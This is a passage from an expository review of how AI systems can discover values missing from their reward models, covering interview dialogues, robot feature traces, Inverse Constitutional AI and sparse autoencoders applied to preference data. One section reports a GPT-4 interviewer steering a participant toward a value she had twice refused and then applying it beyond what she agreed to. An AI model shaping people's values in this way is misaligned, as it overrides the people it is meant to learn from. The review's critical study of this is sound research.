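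After the dialogue, participants labeled 50 episodes themselves. The system predicted a test set of these labels with 68% balanced accuracy (random guessing scores 50%). A version that saw the participants' comments on examples but held no reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, and the corresponding scores were 65% and 53%. The size of this gain is very uncertain with so few people, and its 95% interval is 4 to 27 percentage points.

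In the second study, a small neural network trained on 30 labeled dilemmas from each person reached 79%, better than either version. But the network received each dilemma as 26 numbers describing who would be harmed and how, so somebody had already chosen the variables. In the apple study, the same kind of network reached only 59% after 30 examples per person, while the dialogue used four examples. Asking people to reflect seems most useful when there is little data and no good list of variables to start from.

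### Choosing the next question

People lose patience, so an interviewer should ask the questions that teach it most. Blair and colleagues have their system ask about the episode it is least sure of. If it gives probability p to "respectful" and q to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p − q|

At 50% each, U is 1. At 90% and 10%, U is 0.2.

A more principled rule is to choose the question that should remove the most uncertainty about what the person cares about. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p·log2(p), where the sum runs over the candidate explanations and the result is in bits. The expected information from a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

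expected information = H(now) − Σ P(answer) · H(after that answer)

Suppose the driving assistant has four equally likely explanations for why the family takes the long road: the grandmother, a bakery, avoiding the motorway, and the trees. The entropy over these explanations is 2 bits. For simplicity, assume that exactly one explanation is right and that the family answers honestly.

- "Would you still go that way if your grandmother were away?" is worth 0.81 bits. A "no" settles the matter, but three times in four the answer is "yes", which leaves three explanations.
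- "Is it for a place on the way, or for the road itself?" is worth 1 bit, because either answer rules out two explanations.
- "Why do you go that way?" is worth the full 2 bits if the family can name the reason. If they can name it only half the time, and otherwise say that they don't know, it is worth 1 bit.

The two rules can lead to different questions. Suppose the assistant offers the family two equally long roads with no grandmother, bakery, motorway or trees on either. It can't predict the choice, so U is at its highest, but every explanation gives each road a 50% chance, so the answer provides 0 bits of information. A learner that always asks about its most uncertain case can waste questions where the person has no preference.

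Expected information counts only uncertainty among explanations that the assistant already has, which is a serious weakness when the list is incomplete. If the family takes the long road because the children like the horses in a field, and that reason isn't on the list, no question is scored higher for being able to reveal it. The assistant can set aside some probability for "something not on my list", which makes open questions more valuable, but it has to guess how much. The experiments on people's own lists suggest that it should set aside a lot.

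### Finding values or planting them

An interviewer that suggests candidates may give people ideas they didn't already have. Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" what participants meant by respect, and name five people who revised their ideas after seeing alternatives. They count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be one. But we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the system discovered people's values or introduced them, because participants labeled the test episodes after the dialogue. If the system had persuaded someone to care about garbage, it would also have predicted that person's labels better.

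A conversation that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full shows a different kind of pressure. A participant began by writing that abortion is murder. GPT-4 asked her several questions about her life, then offered a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She objected again, then agreed, but still "only with fellow Christians". But the value then went into a graph meant to guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues treat the conversation as a success because it got from a slogan to a personal value. It also turned her belief that one religion is true into a more tolerant value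 that she had twice refused.

The model's own leanings could affect interviews in less visible ways. *Value Leakage* (2026) argues that a language model's values silently shape its answers. If so, they may also shape the values cards it writes. Leanings may also affect what the model asks. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how a model's preferences for some kinds of information shape a series of questions, but the simulation doesn't include the wording of the questions or any replies in ordinary language.

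Klingefjord and colleagues argue that questions about past choices should resist outside influence, because people find it harder to make up what they paid attention to in a real choice than to repeat a slogan. Participants whose first message sounded ideological were also just as likely as others to agree that their values expressed what they care about. But a person who has been talked into something will usually agree with it too, and the researchers concede that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

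Having people write their own list before they see any suggestions reduces some of the risk, because the interviewer can record which candidates came from whom. The suggested ones then need a further check, and the best is probably behavior from before the interview. If the family already took the long road more often on days when the grandmother was home, the assistant can't have given them the idea that her being home matters. This check doesn't work for variables that never differed between the family's past options. For those, an interviewer could add decoys, as Bond and colleagues did with the item about mentoring, and see whether people endorse suggestions they have no reason to care about.

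### Preferences made during the interview

The worry about planting assumes that people had an answer before anyone asked. Blair and colleagues draw on the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who hold that in complex or unfamiliar matters people construct their preferences instead of revealing ones they already have. Few people have a settled opinion on how a blue square should pick apples respectfully. If this view is right, two careful interviewers could lead the same person to different lists, and there would be no earlier preference to check either list against. Asking more questions would not fix this, because each question might change the preferences it is supposed to measure.

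One reply is that people don't construct preferences from nothing. Blair and colleagues adopt an account in which reflection turns broad, latent values into specific preferences, and those values limit what a person will accept. At least one participant in the apple study kept their original view of respect despite the system's suggestions. Klingefjord and colleagues go further and welcome change, since they regard moving from one value to a wiser one as moral learning.

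How much this matters probably depends on how familiar the choice is. The MBA students had recently chosen a program, and a week later they still ranked the items they had missed almost as high as the ones they had listed. They seem more likely to have forgotten the missed items than to have invented them. For unfamiliar choices, an AI should treat the first answer as provisional and ask again later, with the suggestions reordered or left out. A variable that comes up each time is a safer candidate than one that appears only after a particular prompt.

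All these methods require people to put what they care about into words, and sometimes they can't. In the poster survey, 6% of people gave this as the reason their list was incomplete, and one participant in the study of self-driving cars decided several cases on "first instinct" or "vibes". Someone who can't find the words may still be able to show a robot what they mean by moving its arm.

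## A robot that notices a missing variable and asks to be taught it

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying coffee over their laptop may not stop to explain the problem, but they can push the arm away. If the robot's list includes distance from the laptop, the push is evidence about how much that distance matters. If it doesn't, an ordinary learner changes the weight on something else. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, designed a robot that detects when its list can't explain a push and asks the person to teach it the missing variable. It works as follows:

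1. The robot follows the best path under its current reward function until someone pushes it.
2. It estimates how well the variables on its list explain the push.
3. If they explain it well, the robot adjusts their weights and carries on.
4. If they don't, the robot asks for several short movements along which the missing variable gets weaker. It fits a function to these movements and adds the function to its list with a weight of zero.
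5. The robot then returns to the original push, uses it to set the new weight, and plans a new path.

### Checking whether the list explains a push

The test in step 2 uses a common model of noisy choice, in which people are more likely to choose paths with a higher reward R:

P(path) ∝ e^(β·R(path))

The number β sets how closely people's behavior follows the reward. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and at a high β people almost always choose the best one. Many methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each correction and treat a low value as a sign that the list is incomplete. For a push, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the estimate as

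β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where a is the person's push and a* is the most efficient push that would have changed the listed variables in the same way.

Suppose, for simplicity, that height above the table is the only listed variable. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down with 3 units of force. No smaller push would lower it as much, so the difference is zero and the robot's confidence in its list, β, is very high. Someone who wants the cup away from the laptop pushes sideways with 3 units. The height stays the same, as it would have with no push at all, so the difference is 3² − 0 = 9 and β is low. The robot asks for help if β falls below a threshold that the designer sets.

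This test can raise false alarms. A person who wants the cup lower but pushes clumsily at an angle also wastes force, and the robot can't distinguish this from a missing variable. The test can also miss a real gap when a listed variable happens to explain the push. If someone pushes the arm down to keep hot coffee away from a child's face, the robot will conclude with high confidence that the person wants the cup low. With this test, the driving assistant would still have missed the grandmother, because a positive weight on travel time reproduced the family's choices exactly.

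### Learning the variable

To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places the arm above it and then moves the arm away until the distance seems safe. Bobu and colleagues call this movement a feature trace. The person doesn't have to score any position, because the robot only assumes that the variable's value decreases along the way.

The robot represents the variable as a neural network, f, that gives every state s a number. The probability that state s has more of the variable than state s′, written P(s > s′), follows the driving assistant's logistic model of choice, with f in place of R. Training adjusts the network to minimize

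loss = −Σ log P(s > s′) − λ·Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

The first sum runs over all pairs of states in which s comes before s′ on the same trace. If the network gives the earlier state 0.8 and the later one 0.3, the probability is 0.62 and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If the two values were swapped, the pair would add 0.97. The second sum compares the starts of different traces with each other, and likewise the ends. It is smallest when f gives all the starts the same value and all the ends the same value, and λ sets its weight in the loss.

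A trace of 31 states, about the average in the 2022 paper, yields 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces yield 4,650. These pairs overlap heavily. Repeating one trace ten times would teach the robot no more than giving it once, so the person needs to start from different heights and move in different directions.

If a variable doesn't fall steadily from its highest value to its lowest along any convenient path, the person can also rate how strong it is at the start and end of a trace.

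The traces define the variable, but the robot still needs the original push to learn its weight. It compares the path it had planned with the path that the push implies:

new weight = old weight − α·(F(corrected path) − F(planned path))

F is the variable's total along a path, and α sets the step size. If closeness to the laptop totals 6 on the planned path and 2 on the corrected one, and α is 0.1, the weight, which is a penalty here, rises from 0 to 0.1 × (6 − 2) = 0.4.

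A robot that learns from demonstrations of a whole task has to learn what matters and how much it matters at the same time. With feature traces, it can learn the two separately. Feature traces also cover states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as holding the coffee directly over the keyboard.

### Tests on a seven-joint arm

Bobu and colleagues had an expert teach six variables to a seven-joint Jaco arm. These included height above the table, whether the cup was upright, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, which counted for more in front of the person than at their side. The researchers compared each learned function with the true one at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop variables. With ten, most of the learned functions closely resembled the true ones. For the hardest variable, which penalized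 passing over or between two objects, the learned function matched only the general shape of the true one.

One of the six variables was distance from a laptop that might move, so the expert had to give traces with the laptop in various places. If the laptop is always in one place, the robot can't tell from the traces whether the variable is distance from the laptop or distance from that spot on the table. For a similar reason, the bonus that Google's system gave to one road segment in Nottingham did not carry over to other roads.

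The researchers also had to choose the network's inputs. They described each state with 27 coordinates for the joints and objects and nine numbers for the orientation of the robot's hand. Networks trained on all 36 numbers often picked up accidental correlations, so the main experiments used either positions or orientations alone. An automatic rule for choosing between them was right about 85% of the time. With only the nine coordinates that mattered, the network also learned the fine structure of the two-object variable. Nobody has to list the variables in advance, but the designer's choice of inputs still influences which ones the robot can learn.

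The researchers then compared feature traces with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two variables, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. Both methods received the known variables. One also received up to ten traces, and the other up to ten demonstrations, which were longer than the traces, averaging 61 states. Feature traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data (p < .0001) and led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points. The accuracy of deep inverse reinforcement learning varied a lot with the choice of demonstrations and didn't improve consistently with more of them.

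To see whether non-experts could teach variables, the researchers recruited twelve people with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, the participants taught a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. After practicing on one variable, each person gave ten traces for each of three others. The resulting functions were much more accurate than untrained networks (p < .0001). They were not significantly worse than functions taught by experts in the same simulator (p = .096), but a study of twelve people could easily miss a real difference.

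When the researchers filled a single gap in the list with a novice's function, the reward was still more accurate than one learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the novices did only part of the teaching.

### Teaching the whole list

In the 2022 extension, Bobu and colleagues also started with an empty list. A person teaches the robot each variable with up to ten traces, then gives one to three demonstrations from which it learns the weights. The comparison method, deep inverse reinforcement learning, received up to 10 demonstrations for tasks with one variable, up to 20 for two and up to 30 for three.

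With expert teachers, feature traces again gave more accurate rewards overall (p < .0001). They also led to better paths in the tasks with two or three variables (p = .0097). When only height above the table mattered, the two methods produced equally good paths, so separate teaching seems to help mainly when there are several variables to combine.

Adding one noisy variable to a good list had helped, but rewards built entirely from the novices' noisy variables were not reliably better than rewards learned from demonstrations. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because they had to show three-dimensional movements on a flat screen while the other method used expert data from the real arm. Even so, the result matters for any AI that builds its list from scratch, since errors in several variables can add up. The robot also has no way to reject a badly taught variable. Bobu and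 colleagues suggest repeating the confidence test once the variable is on the list, or showing the person what the robot has learned and letting them decide, but they leave these checks to future work.

### Asking about variables that are already on the list

In later work, Merker and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, where the robot has the right variable on its list but the person has taught that variable badly. Their robot first uses statistical variation in the person's demonstrations to identify poorly taught variables. A language model then judges which candidates are irrelevant to the task.

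The robot then revises its beliefs about the weights before asking any questions. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught variables, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero. When it chooses the questions it expects to give the most information, it therefore tends to offer pairs of paths that differ in the poorly taught variables. It can also name these variables and ask the person to focus on them.

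In simulations with two tabletop scenes, the revised beliefs improved the reward of the robot's chosen paths by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that kept its original beliefs. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the harder settings. In the study with twelve people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the result, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of the variables, so this study doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to sort them itself.

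Asking people to focus on one variable also had a drawback. In the simulations with a single poorly taught variable, performance with explanations rose at first and then declined. The answers helped the robot learn about that variable but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the variable.

This method can't find a variable that is missing from the candidate set. Merker and colleagues mention learned features as one source of candidates, so a robot could first use feature traces to extend its list and then use targeted questions to refine the weights. But the sorting could cause the robot to ignore a variable already on its list. If the language model wrongly classifies a variable as irrelevant, perhaps because few people care about it, that variable's weight starts near zero. When the robot asks the person to focus on other variables,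 it treats this one as having no effect on the answers, so they can't correct the mistake.

### Building variables from simple components

An AI could also construct new variables without asking anyone. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) proposes building them from simple components that a designer supplies. Bobu and colleagues describe the method as joining components with a logical "and". If the driving assistant had one component for passing a certain house and another for whether a car is parked outside, it could combine them into "passes the house when the car is there", which may predict the family's route better than either component alone.

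Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) infers the variables and the reward together. "Nonparametric" means that the model's prior doesn't fix the number of variables in advance, so the number can depend on the data.

These methods need only demonstrations, so nobody has to notice a problem or teach a variable separately. A person can also read a short combination and say whether it is something they care about. That is harder to do with a neural network, although a combination of eight components would also be hard to interpret.

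The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly. Joining 20 yes-or-no components in twos and threes gives 1,330 candidates, and if the assistant has seen only a few dozen trips, many of these will fit by chance. Bobu and colleagues add that Levine's method works well when the world has separate states but doesn't suit continuous ones, such as the positions of an arm. The method also can't find a variable if its components lack the necessary information. If none of them differs between days when the grandmother is home and days when she is away, no combination will either.

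### Learning a reward with no named variables

Mehta and Losey do without a list of variables by training a neural network to score states directly. For each demonstration or correction, their method generates slightly altered versions of the person's path and trains the network to score the original higher. The network also learns from people's rankings of the robot's own paths.

Mehta and Losey compared this approach with feature traces on a real arm, using simulated people as teachers. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections and was scored on regret, which is how far the true reward of the robot's path falls short of the best possible. When the robot already knew every relevant variable, the network matched the feature-trace method on one task and did worse on two. When one or more variables were missing, the network had lower regret on all three tasks. The feature-trace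 method had also received extra teaching that didn't count toward the 20 inputs. The paper describes this as ten traces per missing variable in one passage but refers to only four interactions elsewhere.

This seems to conflict with the finding that feature traces beat a neural network. The results probably differ partly because the network in the earlier comparison learned only from demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's also learned from repeated corrections. The tests also differed. Bobu and colleagues measured accuracy across the arm's whole range, including places far from any training data, whereas Mehta and Losey measured the robot's path on the task it had just practiced. A network could do well on that task without learning a variable that carries over to other tasks.

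Another of their experiments shows how much a missing variable can hurt a method that relies on a list. They simulated 500 people whose preferences depended on three variables. A method given all three did better than the neural network. When the researchers removed one, the method got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated every answer as evidence about the two variables it still had.

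The network is flexible but harder to interpret, because its single score gives people no separate variable to inspect or reject. A feature trace also produces a neural network, but that network represents only the one thing the person chose to teach. In the study by Bobu and colleagues, participants could look at a three-dimensional plot of each function and judge whether the robot had learned what they meant. Mehta and Losey also warn that they can't guarantee their robot will behave safely unless designers impose limits, such as a maximum speed.

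### Knowing when to push and what to teach

Learning from corrections can reveal variables that people would leave out if asked for a list. The business students left out about half of what mattered to them when they had to recall it, but someone who sees a robot carrying coffee over a laptop can correct it without having thought of the laptop beforehand.

The disadvantage is that the robot finds a gap only if a person notices something wrong and intervenes. If nobody is watching, or the harm appears later, the robot has no correction to explain. A website user might never connect a slow decline in the community with the way the site ranks posts, and by the time they did, it would be unclear which decision to correct. An AI that treats the absence of corrections as approval could therefore become confident in a list that has never been properly tested.

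The person also has to know which variable they want to teach. Bobu and colleagues think this is a fair assumption when someone has just made a correction, but their user study didn't test it. They described each variable to the participants and showed them a picture of it, so the participants only had to work out how to convey it. In real use, someone might push the arm away because it makes them uneasy, without knowing whether the cause is its speed, its distance or the knife it is holding.

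Even a person who knows what they want may be unable to show it. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of something too abstract for most people to teach with traces. Rules with a sharp boundary are also awkward to teach this way, because the variable doesn't weaken gradually along a path. And for many things people care about, such as a friendship, nobody can move the world from a state with a lot of it to a state with little just to give a machine an example. But people make choices that affect their friendships, and records of those choices could provide candidate variables.

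## Extracting candidates from records of human choices

Developers of language models collect large records of human choices. They show a person two responses to the same prompt, and the person marks the better one. These records, known as preference data, rarely include a reason. A reward model, a neural network trained to predict the choices, can often pick the response the person preferred, but its score doesn't show which variables matter. Two recent methods use this kind of data to produce a readable list of candidates.

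### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start with the judgments and look for the principles that best allow a language model to reproduce them. Formally, they want the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

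agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

where p_o is the set of original choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices that language model M makes when it follows c, and agreement is the percentage that match. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model looks at a pair of responses and the person's choice, and proposes several principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every pair.
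2. A second model converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm uses these to group principles that are nearly the same.
3. The algorithm draws one principle at random from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to each pair. It votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant".
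5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices and those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

Suppose there are 100 pairs. A principle about length applies to 80 of them and gets 46 right and 34 wrong, for a score of 12. A principle about honesty applies to 20 and gets 15 right, for a score of 10. A principle about comforting the bereaved applies to six and gets all six right, but the 10% rule removes it. Findeis and colleagues use this rule to avoid principles too specific to generalize. Users can change the threshold, but at the default setting the method tends to miss variables that matter a great deal in rare situations.

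Testing candidate values matters more than proposing them. Removing steps 4 and 5 lowered performance on all four datasets tested. On the two where people's supposed preferences ran against the model's own, the resulting constitutions did no better than chance. A language model can easily invent a plausible reason for any choice, and most of these reasons don't carry over to other choices.

### Reproducing choices the model disagrees with

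Language models already share many common human preferences, so they can reproduce typical choices without a constitution. High agreement on them is therefore weak evidence that the constitution is any good, so Findeis and colleagues also used preferences that the model doesn't share.

The first tests used three artificial datasets of 30 pairs, each based on three known rules. The first dataset favored cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The second favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed the second's choices. The constitutions improved agreement on the first and third datasets, kept it high on the second, and often closely matched the true rules.

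The researchers then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. On the original choices, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one. When the choices were reversed, it agreed with 27% of them when asked for the best response, and with 66% when it followed a constitution extracted from 65 other pairs. The constitutions therefore contain information about the choices that the model wouldn't have supplied itself. They don't capture everything, since reversing the judgments GPT-4o made without a constitution would have matched 73%.

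The method can also produce a constitution for one person. Findeis and colleagues took two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare responses to their own prompts, and extracted three principles for each. Each constitution helped a model predict the choices of the user it was made for, but not the other user's. However, these users had made only nine and twelve choices, and the researchers tested each constitution on the same choices they had used to produce it. Random guessing has a 2% chance of matching at least eight out of nine choices, so about two in 100 useless candidates would look excellent.

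Findeis and colleagues also searched for biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the ones that looked suspicious, and tested these on about 13,000 choices. People chose the response with numbered lists in 73% of the relevant pairs in AlpacaEval. They also chose the response the model labeled "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" in 57% of relevant pairs in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. The model marked this principle as relevant to 97% of pairs in both datasets, so it was probably just picking the longer response, and people may have liked the extra content rather than the padding. A principle's wording can therefore be misleading about which variable it tracks.

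Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles are only correlated with the choices, and that different constitutions may explain the same data equally well. The people who made the choices may never have thought about any of the principles.

### Finding variables with a sparse autoencoder

Inverse Constitutional AI relies on a language model to generate reasons for people's choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead first look for consistent differences between paired responses, then examine which of these differences people like.

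The method first converts each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. The result contains information about how the two responses differ, but people can't read it. A sparse autoencoder makes it readable. This small neural network learns to describe each input with a few patterns from a limited set and then to rebuild the input from that description. Because it has only 32 patterns and uses about four for each input, it has to learn patterns that many inputs share.

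In this case, the stock has 32 patterns, and the network rebuilds the difference between two responses roughly as

difference ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + ... + z32·d32

Each d is a pattern of 1,536 numbers that the network learns in training. Each z is the strength of that pattern in this pair, and on average about four of the 32 are nonzero. A z is positive when response A has more of the variable and negative when response B does. Training also rewards the network for rebuilding the difference from the first eight patterns alone, which encourages a mixture of broad and specific variables.

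GPT-5 then puts each pattern into words. It reads five pairs in which the pattern is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers check how well its answers correlate with z. They keep the best description, or discard the variable if even that one has no statistically significant correlation. On average, they keep 19.6 of the 32 variables. When they replace the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarizing data, they keep only 4.9.

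Finally, a regression estimates how each variable is related to people's choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

σ is the same logistic function that the driving assistant used, β is the weight on the variable, α is a constant, and ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, with its own weight γ. People often choose longer responses, so without the length term, the weights on many other variables would reflect that preference. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often people choose a response when it has more of the variable than the other response does.

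### How much the variables explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, using a separate autoencoder for each, and studied five most closely. They include LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), PRISM and a set of Reddit comments where upvotes determined the winner. In Community Alignment, people compared four responses written to express diverse values. HH-RLHF contains judgments about how helpful and harmless an assistant is.

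The researchers used AUC to measure how well the variables predict choices. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to a random pair in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the variables with a reward model based on a three-billion-parameter language model, whose performance they treated as roughly the best achievable.

| Dataset | AUC with the variables | AUC of the reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
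|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is impressive for about four active variables per pair. But on HH-RLHF, most of what predicts people's choices isn't on the list. Part of this loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, because a regression on all 1,536 numbers reaches only 0.647. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the response raised this to 0.674, so some of what people care about seems to depend on what the user asked.

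The embeddings also limit which variables the method can find. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. People surely care whether an answer is true, but this method would probably not discover that they do.

Some people in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, but the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60% of them matched at least one of the pair's four active variables, compared with 33% for four inactive variables picked at random. The gap of 27 percentage points is more informative than the 60%, because some matches occur by chance.

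Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using each method's top ten variables from each of five datasets. Of their own 50 variables, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were in the same regression, 34 and 21 were significant, so each method found something the other missed. The autoencoder's variables tend to be more specific, while Inverse Constitutional AI produces broader principles, such as answering the question directly. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, eight of the broader principles were still significant in the joint regression, compared with four of the autoencoder's variables.

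### Preferences that developers may not want

The strongest preference in the LMArena data was against responses that refused the user's request, which won 31 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this variable was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and that the winning response often contained unsafe content. Inverse Constitutional AI didn't find this preference in the same data.

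The method links each variable to particular pairs, so developers can change the choices behind a variable they don't want. Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal variable was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing scores 25%), and performance on other tests stayed about the same. A list made this way can include preferences like this one against refusals, so it still needs a test of whether people endorse what is on it.

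More oddly, responses in Community Alignment that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although 75% of the participants described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues conclude that people were rejecting irrelevant advice, which fits the examples. In one, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or thrift shopping to help the environment. In another, a user wants help building a first website, and the losing response gives advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy.

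This is the same mistake the driving assistant made. People probably cared whether the response dealt with what the user had asked, and they only appeared to dislike sustainability because it happened to vary along with that. A model trained on these choices might learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it. With a readable list, somebody can at least notice the strange result and look at the examples.

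Some preferences also differ sharply between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt its chances on HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several datasets for training, which could average out preferences that the people behind each dataset hold strongly.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference about a variable is measurable in a dataset if the variable differs between the two responses in at least some pairs. It is expressed if the variable also predicts which response people choose.

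A variable can be missing from a list of strong preferences because people showed little preference about it on average, or because the responses they compared never differed in it. In 12% of Community Alignment pairs, one response made the answer depend on the user's circumstances while the other gave a definite recommendation. This difference changed the win rate by only one point, so people had a chance to show a preference and, on average, showed almost none. If the responses had never differed in this way, the variable's absence from the list would be no evidence that people don't care about it.

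The autoencoder doesn't need people's choices to find which preferences a dataset could measure, so a developer can run it before paying people to judge the responses. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the datasets measure different preferences. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model refuses to answer. Community Alignment's came from asking one model for four responses with "diverse values", and they differ more in content, such as how much they discuss social justice. Someone who wanted to learn about values from PRISM would mostly learn how people like a chatbot to handle controversial topics.

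A developer who finds that a variable can't be measured can generate new responses that differ in it. This answers the objection that the method can't find a variable that never differs, but only if the developer has already thought of the variable. Asking a language model for more diverse responses helps, but adds only the kinds of diversity the model can produce.

An average weight near zero can also hide disagreement, as when half the participants like jokes and half dislike them equally. Movva and colleagues therefore estimated how much each weight varies from person to person. The most divisive variable in Community Alignment was whether a response used paragraphs or lists. Its weight averaged −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but its standard deviation between people was 0.42, almost twice that of any other variable. They estimate that 18% of participants preferred paragraphs.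 Learning each person's weight for this one variable from up to 16 conversations improved predictions by only about 1%, but a developer could use the same approach to personalize formatting without personalizing political content.

### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, criticize Inverse Constitutional AI for leaving out how the principles combine. They point out that a flat list doesn't settle which principles apply in a given context or what to do when they conflict. Two of the researchers, Findeis and Mullins, also worked on the original method.

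Suppose three principles on a list apply to a pair of responses. The most reliable one favors response A because it is more accurate, while the two less reliable ones favor response B because it is shorter and friendlier. With the same list, B wins under majority vote, but A wins under priority vote, which follows the most reliable principle that applies.

Clifford and colleagues tested how much this matters on PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, using six sets of language models. When a language model read the whole constitution and chose a response, its choice agreed with a majority vote of the same principles only 73% of the time. On new data, the model's choices matched people's 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the vote.

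They suggest that the language model does better partly because it can add criteria of its own. This is a problem for anyone using the method to find missing variables. A constitution could omit an important variable and still score well, because the model applying it already takes that variable into account. Counting votes is less accurate, but it better reflects what the list contains.

Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favored only 72% of the time. The same model gave the same answer on repeated runs 81% of the time, so randomness explains much of the disagreement but not all.

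Better principles reduce the first of these problems. Clifford and colleagues tested a refinement, ICAI+, that discards weak principles early and has a language model rewrite middling ones after seeing examples where they succeed and fail. Majority vote then reached 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%, and the two agreed 78% of the time, but agreement between different models barely changed.

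Another response is to learn weights for the principles. Findeis and colleagues mention this as a promising extension, and Movva and colleagues already do it by combining their variables in a regression to predict choices. This gives a definite but simple rule, in which each variable has the same weight whatever the user asks. The rule would penalize sustainability as much in a conversation about climate change as in one about evening wear.

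More complicated rules may not do better. Clifford and colleagues also tried decision trees, which check one principle at a time and branch on the result. With the original principles, these matched only 58.0% of choices, probably because trees are very inefficient at counting votes. To reproduce a majority vote of 29 principles exactly, a tree needs at least 2^14, or 16,384, end points, while a priority vote needs only 59. If people weigh many small considerations at once, a tree small enough to read will miss most of them.

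People may also judge a list of principles differently from each principle in it. *Beyond Preferences*, a 2026 study of constitutions, compared principles from Inverse Constitutional AI with principles that also draw on people's stated reasons and values. When participants rated the principles individually, they showed no significant preference for either set. Factuality came only 10th out of 20, although it had been an important factor when people chose between whole constitutions. Asking people to approve candidates one by one could therefore give a poor idea of which list they want an AI to follow.

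### Several explanations for each choice

Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model explain each choice in a single pass, which may produce only the most obvious reasons. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have a language model debate each choice from the perspectives of several personas. They derive principles from the competing explanations that result, then use those principles to predict choices with either a language model or a decision tree.

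On MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, two collections of preferences about creative work, the method predicted choices better on average than earlier methods based on principles, and better than prompting a model to deliberate. Creative writing is a sensible test because a reader may like one story for its plot and another for its voice, and a single explanation will often miss one of these reasons.

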